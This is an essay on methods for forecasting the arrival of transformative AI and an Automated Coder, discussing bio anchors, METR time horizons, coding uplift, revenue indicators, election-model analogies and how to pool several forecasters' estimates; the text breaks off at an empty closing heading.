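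Cotra began by estimating the computing power that developers would need to train such an AI. Nobody knew the amount, so she based a range of guesses on biology. Davidson quotes estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations by the age of 30, and that the nervous systems of all animals performed about 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. For comparison, GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train. Other guesses were for an AI on the scale of the human brain that had to learn from tasks lasting seconds, hours or years, with longer tasks requiring more computing power. Cotra weighted the guesses and combined them into a probability distribution over the amount needed.

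Next, Cotra projected how much computing power a developer could afford in each future year, as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms became more efficient. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's amount.

A simple model in Davidson's report shows how the arithmetic works. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ calculations, so each factor of ten gets 4%, and puts the other 20% on larger amounts. By 2020 developers had passed about 2.7 factors of ten without reaching AGI, which rules out 11% of the probability and leaves 89%. If the largest training run then grows by another 3.3 factors of ten by 2036, it covers a further 13%, so the chance of AGI by then is 13/89, or 15%. Growth of 6.3 factors of ten instead would nearly double that chance.

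In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so mainly because she had come to think that AI capable of automating most AI research would count as transformative, since it would soon produce AI that could do everything else. Such an AI might also need training only on short tasks, which would take less computing power. Cotra had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, and AI had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters expected.

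Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters, and Alexander attributes most of the error in the original report to a single input. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make computing power about 30% more effective each year. According to Epoch AI, the improvement was about 200%. With smaller errors included, effective computing power grew 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 times. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. The report's strange-looking guesses from biology about how much computing power was needed mattered less than this growth rate, which few people disputed, because an error of a factor of ten in those guesses moves the date by less than two years, even at the slower rate.

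The 30% came mostly from one study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve at very different speeds on easy and hard tasks. In 2023 Davidson published an updated model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it, the median moved to 2030.

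A sensitivity analysis, which reruns a model with each uncertain input set to other plausible values, could have exposed the problem. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but the model used a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised this as overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

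*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that the whole method was unsound. Multiplying five rough guesses works well if each is within about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel and the result is typically within a factor of five. It fails if one of the guesses is unrelated to the quantity being estimated, and averaging several such guesses only hides the problem. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, more than 90% of which comes from nematode worms. Alexander argues in defence of bio anchors that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes the result.

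Alexander has the better case about the date, since correcting the growth rates removes most of the error. It is less clear that anyone would have published a median of 2030 in 2020. A commenter on the essay says that an institution can always find someone who will sincerely write a long report whose conclusion doesn't shock it. Davidson acknowledges a milder version of this in the 2021 report, where he sometimes adjusted the inputs based on whether the resulting probability seemed reasonable. A prior set this way partly reflects what its author already believed.

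The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's dates on other grounds, arguing that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first. Alexander thinks no such breakthrough has happened, while the essay points to models that reason longer before answering. Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates holds either way, because AI is more likely to reach a milestone if there are several routes to it instead of one.

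Cotra now works at METR and relies more on direct observation of AI systems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts of AI's software engineering ability for all of 2026 already seemed much too conservative. Mother Jones reports that by November she said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", though she also called for much more concrete evidence.

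### Showing how much the prior matters

Defensible priors for the same milestone can differ by a factor of ten or more. In the table above, the chance of AGI within ten years is 0.9% with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and 12% with Laplace's rule, both counting from 1956. Even with this spread, it is better to state a prior, treat it as a starting point, and show how much it affects the final answer, because a forecaster who refuses to state a prior still has one that nobody else can examine.

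Updating a prior is easiest with odds. A probability of 12% means odds of 12 to 88. If the evidence is twenty times as likely when AGI is less than ten years away as when it isn't, the odds become 240 to 88, or 73%. The same evidence raises a prior of 0.9% to only 15%. A reader who sees only the 73% would not realise how much it depends on the prior. If the evidence is instead a thousand times as likely, the two priors lead to 99% and 90%, so the choice between them matters much less.

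The prior also has to leave out any evidence the forecaster plans to use later. Someone who starts the count in 2012 because deep learning works has already used that success to raise the ten-year chance under Laplace's rule from 12% to 40%. Raising the 40% for the same reason would count the success twice. Cotra's prior overlaps in the same way with any indicator that tracks the growth of computing power.

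## Choosing indicators and estimating their errors

A forecaster needs evidence to update a prior. For AI milestones, most of that evidence comes from indicators, which are measurable quantities that carry noisy information about the milestone. Somebody should be able to measure the indicator now, it should change as the milestone gets closer, and the forecaster should know what level corresponds to the milestone. A thermometer in a pan of water is an ideal indicator of boiling because anyone can read it, the reading rises as the water gets closer to boiling, and the threshold is known to be 100°C.

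None of the usual indicators passes all three tests. METR can measure an AI model's time horizon fairly well, but nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, has a clearer threshold, but estimates published in 2026 range from 1.04 to 4. The Epoch Capabilities Index and AI companies' revenue are easy to track monthly but hard to connect to any milestone.

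### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives AI models and people the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who finished it. Each model attempts each task six times.

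Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes k about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives 8 minutes, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks.

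The curve averages over large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR needs tasks that a model often fails in order to find where its success rate drops to 50%. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only five of those 31, and the other lengths were estimates. The collection soon had too few long tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned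 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

New tasks can solve this problem, but they change the measurement. The January update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR published results on a new and harder set of tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The original paper had found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

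METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. The newest models were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show progress but can't be converted into a doubling time. This progress matters more for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) than for AC, because a researcher has to decide what is worth testing.

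### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon is now H hours and doubles every d months, it will reach a threshold of T hours in

d × log₂(T/H) months

From 27 hours, a working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, or about 9 months at METR's latest rate. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. Two forecasters who accept all of METR's data and agree that the trend will continue could therefore expect AC in late summer 2027 or in autumn 2028, depending on which threshold they choose.

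The required success rate matters too. The table assumes that the 80% horizon is now 5.4 hours.

| Threshold for the milestone | Months away if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Months away if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month at 50% success | 9 | 18 |
| One working year at 50% success | 22 | 43 |
| One working year at 80% success | 31 | 60 |
| Three working years at 80% success | 36 | 71 |

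Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon needed for AC from three years to one, which shortened the wait by about half a year at the faster rate. Each tenfold change in the threshold changes the wait by a year at the faster rate and by nearly two years at the slower one.

The doubling time may shrink. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon at 50% success reaches a working year in 17 months instead of 22, and becomes infinite after 36 months. An infinite horizon would only mean that the AI does as well as people on tasks of any length. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to AC.

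Even the meaning of a one-year task is unclear. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. This description does not clearly extend to one-year tasks, because a new hire would learn the project during the year. It would also be impractical for METR to time such tasks by paying people to spend a year on each one.

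### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. When a benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can replace it, so the ECI should stay useful longer than any single set of tasks. A lucky result on one benchmark also has less effect on the combined score.

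The ECI's weakness is that a threshold such as 190 means nothing without other scores to compare it with, whereas a time horizon of one month at least suggests what an AI can do. A forecaster can convert the score into a time horizon using a rule of thumb that the writer Ramez Naam describes in *The Real World vs the Graphs*: about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. In its summer update, the AI Futures Project put ECI growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, the time horizon doubles three times a year, or every four months, which is close to METR's 3.6 months.

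The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both measures depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, since developers can train models more easily on tasks a computer can mark. After the conversion, the forecaster still has to decide what time horizon the milestone requires.

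### Random error and the gap between tests and work

Some of the error in an indicator is random. A model may be lucky in its six attempts at a task, or the people METR timed may have been unusually slow that day. More attempts, tasks and people reduce this error. But if all the tasks are tidier than real work, adding more of them doesn't help. With n independent measurements that share the same gap between the measure and the milestone,

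typical error of the average = √(gap² + random error²/n)

Suppose a time horizon overstates what AI can do in real work by a factor of ten, which is 3.3 doublings, and each measurement also has a random error of one doubling. A single measurement will typically be off by 3.5 doublings. The average of a hundred measurements will still be off by 3.3 doublings, or about a year of progress at METR's latest rate.

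ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons themselves by only 14%. But if METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress at the latest rate. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

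The gap between METR's tasks and real work is probably larger than any of these errors. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences that METR acknowledges, including that models don't have to deal with other agents and that few tasks punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

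Naam tries to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, charted the monthly success rate of AI agents on tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them from January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and in November a second OpenAI report of the same name extended the series with revised methods. From these, Naam calculates an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google DeepMind and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

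Naam points out that exponential growth would soon make up for a fixed gap. At METR's latest rate, a 33-fold gap would take 18 months to make up. The more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

Some of the gap comes from measuring time differently. METR counts the hours a capable newcomer would need, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. If experts are ten times as fast, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold and would close in about half a year on METR's trend.

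The claim about growth depends on using 80% success. According to OpenAI, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. A logistic curve through each month's two results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation is rough, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the two results, but it suggests that Naam and METR could both be right, with agents becoming able to do much longer tasks in real work without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

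OpenAI's data may also understate progress. Researchers gave agents more complex work as the year went on, so a four-hour task in October may have been harder than one in March. Agents also succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A shift towards the second kind of task would lower the overall success rate even if agents were improving at both. In addition, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, the task lengths are estimates, and the September charts leave out cases where the outcome was unclear.

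These are good reasons not to read the 9 and 16 minutes too literally, but they don't justify a forecast that treats a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of an experienced researcher's work. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. A company that gave up its software engineers would have nobody to do this, so for AC the slow growth at 80% is more relevant than the faster growth at 50%. But Witkin goes too far, because the agents that improved on METR's tasks during 2026 also improved on OpenAI's real ones.

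### Coding uplift

An uplift of 4x means that programmers with AI do in one day what would otherwise take them four. Uplift is a much more direct indicator of AC than a test score is, and the threshold for AC is less uncertain. In the summer Kokotajlo put the uplift at AC at about 20x, while the AI Futures Project's full model gives 32x. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, using the higher threshold moves the forecast back by only three or four months.

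Current uplift is harder to estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4x (the geometric mean of their answers). A METR study published in February found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought these figures were too low. The surveys and the study covered different people and AI models, so some of the difference may be real, but both methods have serious errors.

METR's errors in measuring uplift come mainly from who takes part in its studies. METR has to compare work done with AI to work done without it, and people who find AI very useful don't want to give it up. Suppose half of all programmers have an uplift of 3x and the other half 1.1x. The geometric mean is 1.8x, but if only the second group joins, the study will find 1.1x. People who do join can also withhold the tasks they would least like to do without AI. The problem gets worse as AI improves, which is when measuring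 uplift matters most.

A survey avoids this problem by asking people to imagine working without AI, which they may not do well. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People may also count work they would never have done by hand. If AI takes an hour to build a chart that would have taken a programmer ten, the uplift on that job is 10x, but the programmer hasn't saved nine hours if nobody needed the chart. Enthusiasts are probably more likely to answer a survey, and Anthropic's staff have an interest in their product looking good.

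Later self-reports are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes informal Slack polls and interviews that METR used in its November investigation. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, although METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two numbers can differ without anyone exaggerating, because computing power and experiments also limit the pace of research, but the 12x estimate is hard to take at face value.

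The forecast depends heavily on the starting value. The table shows how long uplift would take to reach 20x from each starting estimate if uplift minus one doubles every five months.

| Uplift at the start | Where the number comes from | Months to 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's study, low end | 44 |
| 1.2x | METR's study, high end | 33 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate, summer 2026 | 21 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |
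| 12x | Anthropic employees, autumn 2026 (all work, not only coding) | 4 |

Surveys are more useful for measuring growth. Anthropic employees' answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the reported gain (uplift minus one) increased twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees always report three times the true gain, the true gain rose from 0.08 to 1, still a twelvefold increase. A constant exaggeration therefore cancels out, though one that grows as people become more excited about AI does not. Taken literally, the survey implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model available in April was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

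OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that resembles the definition of AC. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. AC would require a headcount answer of roughly 100%. The answers are hypothetical, and losing colleagues for three months is easier than losing them for good. But the question is easy to repeat every few months, and nobody has to work without AI to answer it.

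### AI company revenue

Revenue is the easiest of the four to measure. It is also harder to inflate than a survey answer because customers have to pay. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. It uses this relationship as one of three ways to estimate when AC will arrive, but gives uplift the most weight.

To use revenue as an indicator, a forecaster has to guess how much a company with AC would earn and how fast its revenue will grow until then. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. OpenAI's was growing about threefold a year when Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* compared it with earlier companies, which was faster than Google's twofold growth in the year it first reached $10 billion. If two forecasters' guesses at the revenue needed for AC differ tenfold,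 their dates will differ by one year at Anthropic's rate and by just over two at OpenAI's.

Revenue can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. A company earns more if it moves computing power from research to serving customers, even if this slows down its next model. It earns nothing directly from models it keeps for its own researchers, such as the unreleased ones behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. Prices also fall quickly. The newsletter One Useful Thing (2026) reports that the cost of one correct answer on a test of graduate-level science questions has dropped from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, so an AI company would now have to sell 750 times as many of those answers to earn the same amount.

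## Combining the prior and the indicators into one probability

Multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio works well when a forecaster has one indicator. Combining the evidence is harder when several indicators disagree and partly reflect the same information. US election forecasters have worked on this problem for decades, because the economy and the polls often point to different winners.

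### Weighing the economy against the polls

The prior in an election model comes from what political scientists call the fundamentals. In the main ones Gelman and colleagues describe, the candidate of the party in power tends to do better when the economy is growing strongly, the president is popular, and the party isn't seeking a third straight term. Fitting these factors to past elections gives a predicted vote share and an idea of how far such predictions usually miss. Polls measure opinion directly, but pollsters may reach the wrong mix of people, and voters may change their minds before election day.

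Suppose the fundamentals point to 52% of the vote for a candidate in a two-way race, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard deviation is the typical size of the error. If errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the result lands within one standard deviation of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. The polls put the same candidate at 49%, with a standard deviation of 2. Precision weighting gives each estimate a weight of one over its squared standard deviation, so an estimate with half the error counts four times as much:

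combined estimate = (52/4² + 49/2²) / (1/4² + 1/2²) = 49.6%

combined standard deviation = 1/√(1/4² + 1/2²) = 1.8 points

The candidate needs more than 50% of the vote to win. A normal curve centred on 49.6 with a standard deviation of 1.8 has 41% of its area above 50, so the candidate has a 41% chance of winning. The fundamentals alone would have given a 69% chance, and the polls alone 31%.

Polls become a better guide as election day approaches, so their weight should grow during the campaign. Six months earlier, a forecaster might give the same 49% a standard deviation of 6 points. The combined estimate would then be 51.1% and the chance of winning 63%. The fundamentals can also show which way the polls are likely to move. Gelman and colleagues argue that a well-informed forecaster in July 1988 should have allowed for a shift towards George H. W. Bush.

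The prior's standard deviation has to cover uncertainty about the prior's inputs. The Economist's model for the 2020 election used the latest figures for the fundamentals without allowing for how they might change by November. Gelman and colleagues expect that allowing for such changes would have made the model less confident of a Biden victory early in the campaign.

A simpler model could predict the winner directly, but it would waste most of the information in past elections. Landslides are easy to predict and near-ties are mostly decided by chance, so knowing who won adds little in either case, whereas the vote share is always informative. AI forecasters have an even stronger reason to forecast a continuous quantity first, because the answer to "has an Automated Coder (AC) arrived?" has been no every month so far, while uplift and computing power have changed a great deal.

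### Polls that are wrong together

In 2016 the polls in some Midwestern states overestimated Hillary Clinton's support by several points, partly because they included too many highly educated voters and pollsters didn't adjust for it. Another poll with the same fault would not have corrected the error. Gelman and colleagues cite research showing that state polls miss by about twice their stated margin of error, which covers only random variation in who responds.

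Suppose a forecaster has ten polls, each with a random error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the average has an error of 3/√10, or about 0.9. If the polls also share a bias that is typically 2 points in size, the error of the average is

√(2² + 3²/10) = 2.2 points

Adding more polls can never bring the standard error of their average below 2. The ten polls are as informative as about 2.7 polls that each had the same total error but no shared bias, so their effective sample size is about 2.7. A thousand polls would have an effective sample size of only 3.2.

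Ignoring the shared bias has a large effect on the final probability. If the ten polls average 49% and the prior is 52% as before, a forecaster who uses an error of 0.9 gives the candidate an 18% chance. With the correct error of 2.2, the chance is 44%.

Errors are also correlated across states, so a candidate who beats expectations in North Dakota will probably do so in South Dakota. A model that treated the states as independent would underestimate the chance that a candidate wins, or loses, all the close ones.

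The prior and the polls can share errors too. If two estimates have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the best weight on the first is

(s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

With no correlation, the fundamentals in the example get a weight of 20%. With a correlation of 0.5, they get zero, and the forecaster should use only the polls. AI forecasters who combine a prior like Cotra's with benchmark scores could easily face a correlation this high. They have to guess its value because they lack the past results that election forecasters can use to estimate theirs.

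### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. Effective computing power plays the role in this model that vote share plays in an election model. It is the computing power used to train the leading AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The model projects the growth of a leading company's computing power and research staff, and estimates how fast its algorithms will improve as a result. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding, which makes effective computing power grow faster. AC arrives when effective computing power reaches a required level.

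The forecaster chooses a range of values for each uncertain input. The model runs many times, each time drawing a value from every range, and the probability of AC by 2030 is the share of runs in which AC arrives by then. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), data support only some of these values and the rest are intuitive guesses. Prior beliefs enter through the model's structure, the chosen ranges, and the forecasters' adjustments to the output, rather than through a separate prior like the one from the economy.

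The effective computing power that AC requires is especially hard to estimate. The first version extended the trend in time horizons to whatever length the forecaster thought AC would need. The result therefore depended heavily on whether each doubling is easier than the last. The blogger titotal had criticised an earlier model for assuming that it is. The August version has two alternatives, one of which extends the relationship between AI capability and the leading company's revenue to the revenue the forecaster would expect at AC.

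The other method uses coding uplift, which the model relates to capability through a curve. According to the AI Futures Project, the curve depends on today's uplift, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and the capability at which AI can do all of them. Forecasters who use time horizons or revenue get the capability needed for AC from the trend in that indicator. If they use uplift, they enter its current growth rate and the model calculates the capability needed.

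The model runs each method separately and mixes the results using weights that each forecaster chooses. If a method with a weight of 50% gives AC a 60% chance by some date, and two others with weights of 25% each give it 50% and 30%, the mixture gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 30%, or 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo gives the uplift method a weight of 49.9%. According to a reader of the update, the AI Futures Project's results for this method alone have a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance of AC by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

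A mixture gives a wider distribution than precision weighting. If we mixed the two election estimates, giving the fundamentals 20% and the polls 80%, the average would still be 49.6%, but the standard deviation would be 2.8 points instead of 1.8, which is wider than for the polls alone. This is because precision weighting assumes the estimates are independent measurements of the same thing, so each one reduces the error, while a mixture assumes they are competing accounts and spreads the probability across them. The mixture is safer for AC because there are no past arrivals we could use to estimate how large or how independent the errors are.

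### A worked forecast from coding uplift

The AI Futures Project also offers a simple version of the uplift method that anyone can check by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now U, AC needs an uplift of A, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, AC arrives in

d × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1)) months

With Kokotajlo's August estimates (2x now, 20x needed, doubling every 5 months), reaching AC takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts it in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with the two inputs forecasters disagree on most.

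| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | August 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4x | June 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The 1.2x is METR's upper estimate, and the 4x is Anthropic staff's own estimate. The 3.6 months is roughly what Anthropic's surveys imply. Every cell assumes the same trend and the same requirement for AC, but the earliest and latest dates are still more than three and a half years apart.

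The nine cells can also stand in for the full model's many runs. If all nine are equally likely, AC has a 67% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because six of the nine dates fall before then, and an 11% chance of arriving after 2030. This treats current uplift and the doubling time as unrelated, but they may be related, because someone who thinks Anthropic's staff exaggerate will probably doubt both the level and the growth they report. If only three combinations are possible (1.2x with 8 months, 2x with 5 months, and 4x with 3.6 months), the chance of AC by the end of 2028 is still 67%, but the chance that it arrives after 2030 rises to 33%. A model that draws each input independently can therefore get the middle of the forecast right but understate the chance of very early or very late dates.

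In Kokotajlo's version, the full model's median date for uplift is about seven months earlier than the simple calculation's, even though the full model typically requires an uplift of 32x. In the full model, uplift grows faster than exponentially as AC approaches, and AI that automates research also speeds up its own improvement.

The method can also go wrong at the last step. A reader of the August update objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that a company could do without programmers. If AI makes each programmer 100 times as fast but still needs someone to plan the work, a company that fires all its programmers gets nothing done. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much of the work remains. That is reasonable while programmers are handing over one kind of task after another, but less convincing for the last few tasks. If only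 people can do those, they would make little difference to today's uplift but could delay AC for years.

### Whether agreement justifies more confidence

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave almost the same date for AC, and took this as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. The update also describes a fourth method, which compares the pace of events with the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had AI automating coding 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's speed, this would take 28 months, until mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until early 2028.

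These methods use different data. If employees exaggerate their uplift, that doesn't affect what customers pay, and a flaw in METR's tasks doesn't change the results of a staff survey. The agreement between the methods therefore makes it less likely that the forecast results from a single faulty indicator.

But one person chose the inputs, and several of those choices could have moved the dates by months. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the authors assumed five- to sevenfold because they expected growth to slow. At those rates, each tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. Using 5 months for the doubling time of uplift instead of 3.6 delayed AC by six months. Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon needed for AC, which made that method's date earlier. Each choice is defensible, but someone who already expects AC around the end of 2027 will probably find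 the choices that lead to that date more natural. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Eli Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results first.

The three methods also share most of their components, including the projections of computing power and staff and the account of how AI speeds up research. Brendan Halstead notes that nobody had updated the input data since December 2025. If effective computing power is growing faster than projected, all three dates could be too late. *AI 2027* is not an independent check on Kokotajlo's views either, since he co-wrote it.

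A rough calculation shows why close agreement is ambiguous. Suppose the date from each method has a standard deviation of 18 months. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three dates fall within six months of each other is only about 3%. If the methods share most of their error, and the independent part has a standard deviation of only 6 months, the chance is 24%. Agreement this close is eight times as likely when the methods share errors, so it should make a forecaster suspect that they do. But it would be just as likely if the methods were independent and far more accurate than the forecaster had thought, with errors of only 6 months each. Kokotajlo's conclusion requires the second explanation, and a forecaster can't tell from the agreement which explanation is true. Averaging the three dates reduces the error to about 10 months if the 18-month errors are independent, but only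 to about 17 if the methods share most of their error.

Changing the forecaster also mattered more than changing the indicator. After their own adjustments to the model, the authors' median dates for AC ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, a wider spread than Kokotajlo got from his different methods. A better test would have a different person choose the inputs for each method, without seeing anyone else's results.

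The mixture doesn't become narrower when the methods agree, because mixing three identical curves gives the same curve back. Any extra confidence has to come from the forecaster. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's and moved it one month earlier because of the comparison with *AI 2027*. Even this small increase in confidence seems hard to justify, given how much the methods have in common.

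### Pooling several people's forecasts

Lifland and colleagues published a separate forecast for each author in August. The last column below gives the chance of AC by January 2030. Kokotajlo's figure is a rough interpolation between the published points.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 88% |
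| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 60% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 50% |

Someone who needs a single number could take the mean of the three probabilities (66%) or the median (60%). A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which are 7.3 to 1, 1.5 to 1 and 1 to 1. Their product is 11, and the cube root of 11 is 2.2, which gives a probability of 69%.

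These answers are close enough that few decisions would depend on the choice of method. The method matters much more when a forecaster gives an extreme probability. The next table adds a fourth forecaster who thinks AC by January 2030 is very unlikely.

| Method | Three authors | With a fourth forecaster at 1% | With a fourth forecaster at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| Median | 60% | 55% | 55% |
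| Geometric mean of odds | 69% | 37% | 24% |

The mean and median barely change if one forecaster answers 0.1% instead of 1%, although 0.1% claims far more certainty. The geometric mean of odds falls much more. This is an advantage if the forecaster has good grounds for that certainty, but a serious weakness if they typed a very small number to mean "no". A single answer of zero would make the pooled probability zero, whatever everyone else thought.

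None of these methods gives a probability higher than Kokotajlo's 88%, but the right combined probability can be more extreme than any individual forecast. If the three authors had all started at 50% and then each seen independent evidence, we should multiply their odds without taking the cube root, which gives 11 to 1, or 92%. In reality they use the same model and have read mostly the same reports, so multiplying would count the same evidence up to three times. How far to move from an average towards 92% depends on how much of their evidence is independent.

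Pooling whole distributions avoids choosing a date in advance. An equal mixture of the three authors' curves averages their probabilities at every date, so it gives AC a 66% chance by January 2030, the same as the mean. Rough interpolation between the published points puts the mixture's median in the second half of 2028 and its 90% date in the 2040s. Averaging the three median dates instead would give December 2028 but would not show the range.

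A mixture is a sensible default for a group like this, because it keeps each author's view of the late dates. If there are many forecasters and some may have misread the question, the median is safer. The individual forecasts should be published alongside any pooled number, because a pooled 66% hides that one author thinks AC by 2030 is a toss-up while another thinks it is nearly certain. One reader of the August update complained that if the authors couldn't persuade each other, others had little reason to change their minds. Another reader had the better argument, finding the disagreement interesting in itself because the three had similar information.

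### Allowing for mistakes in the model

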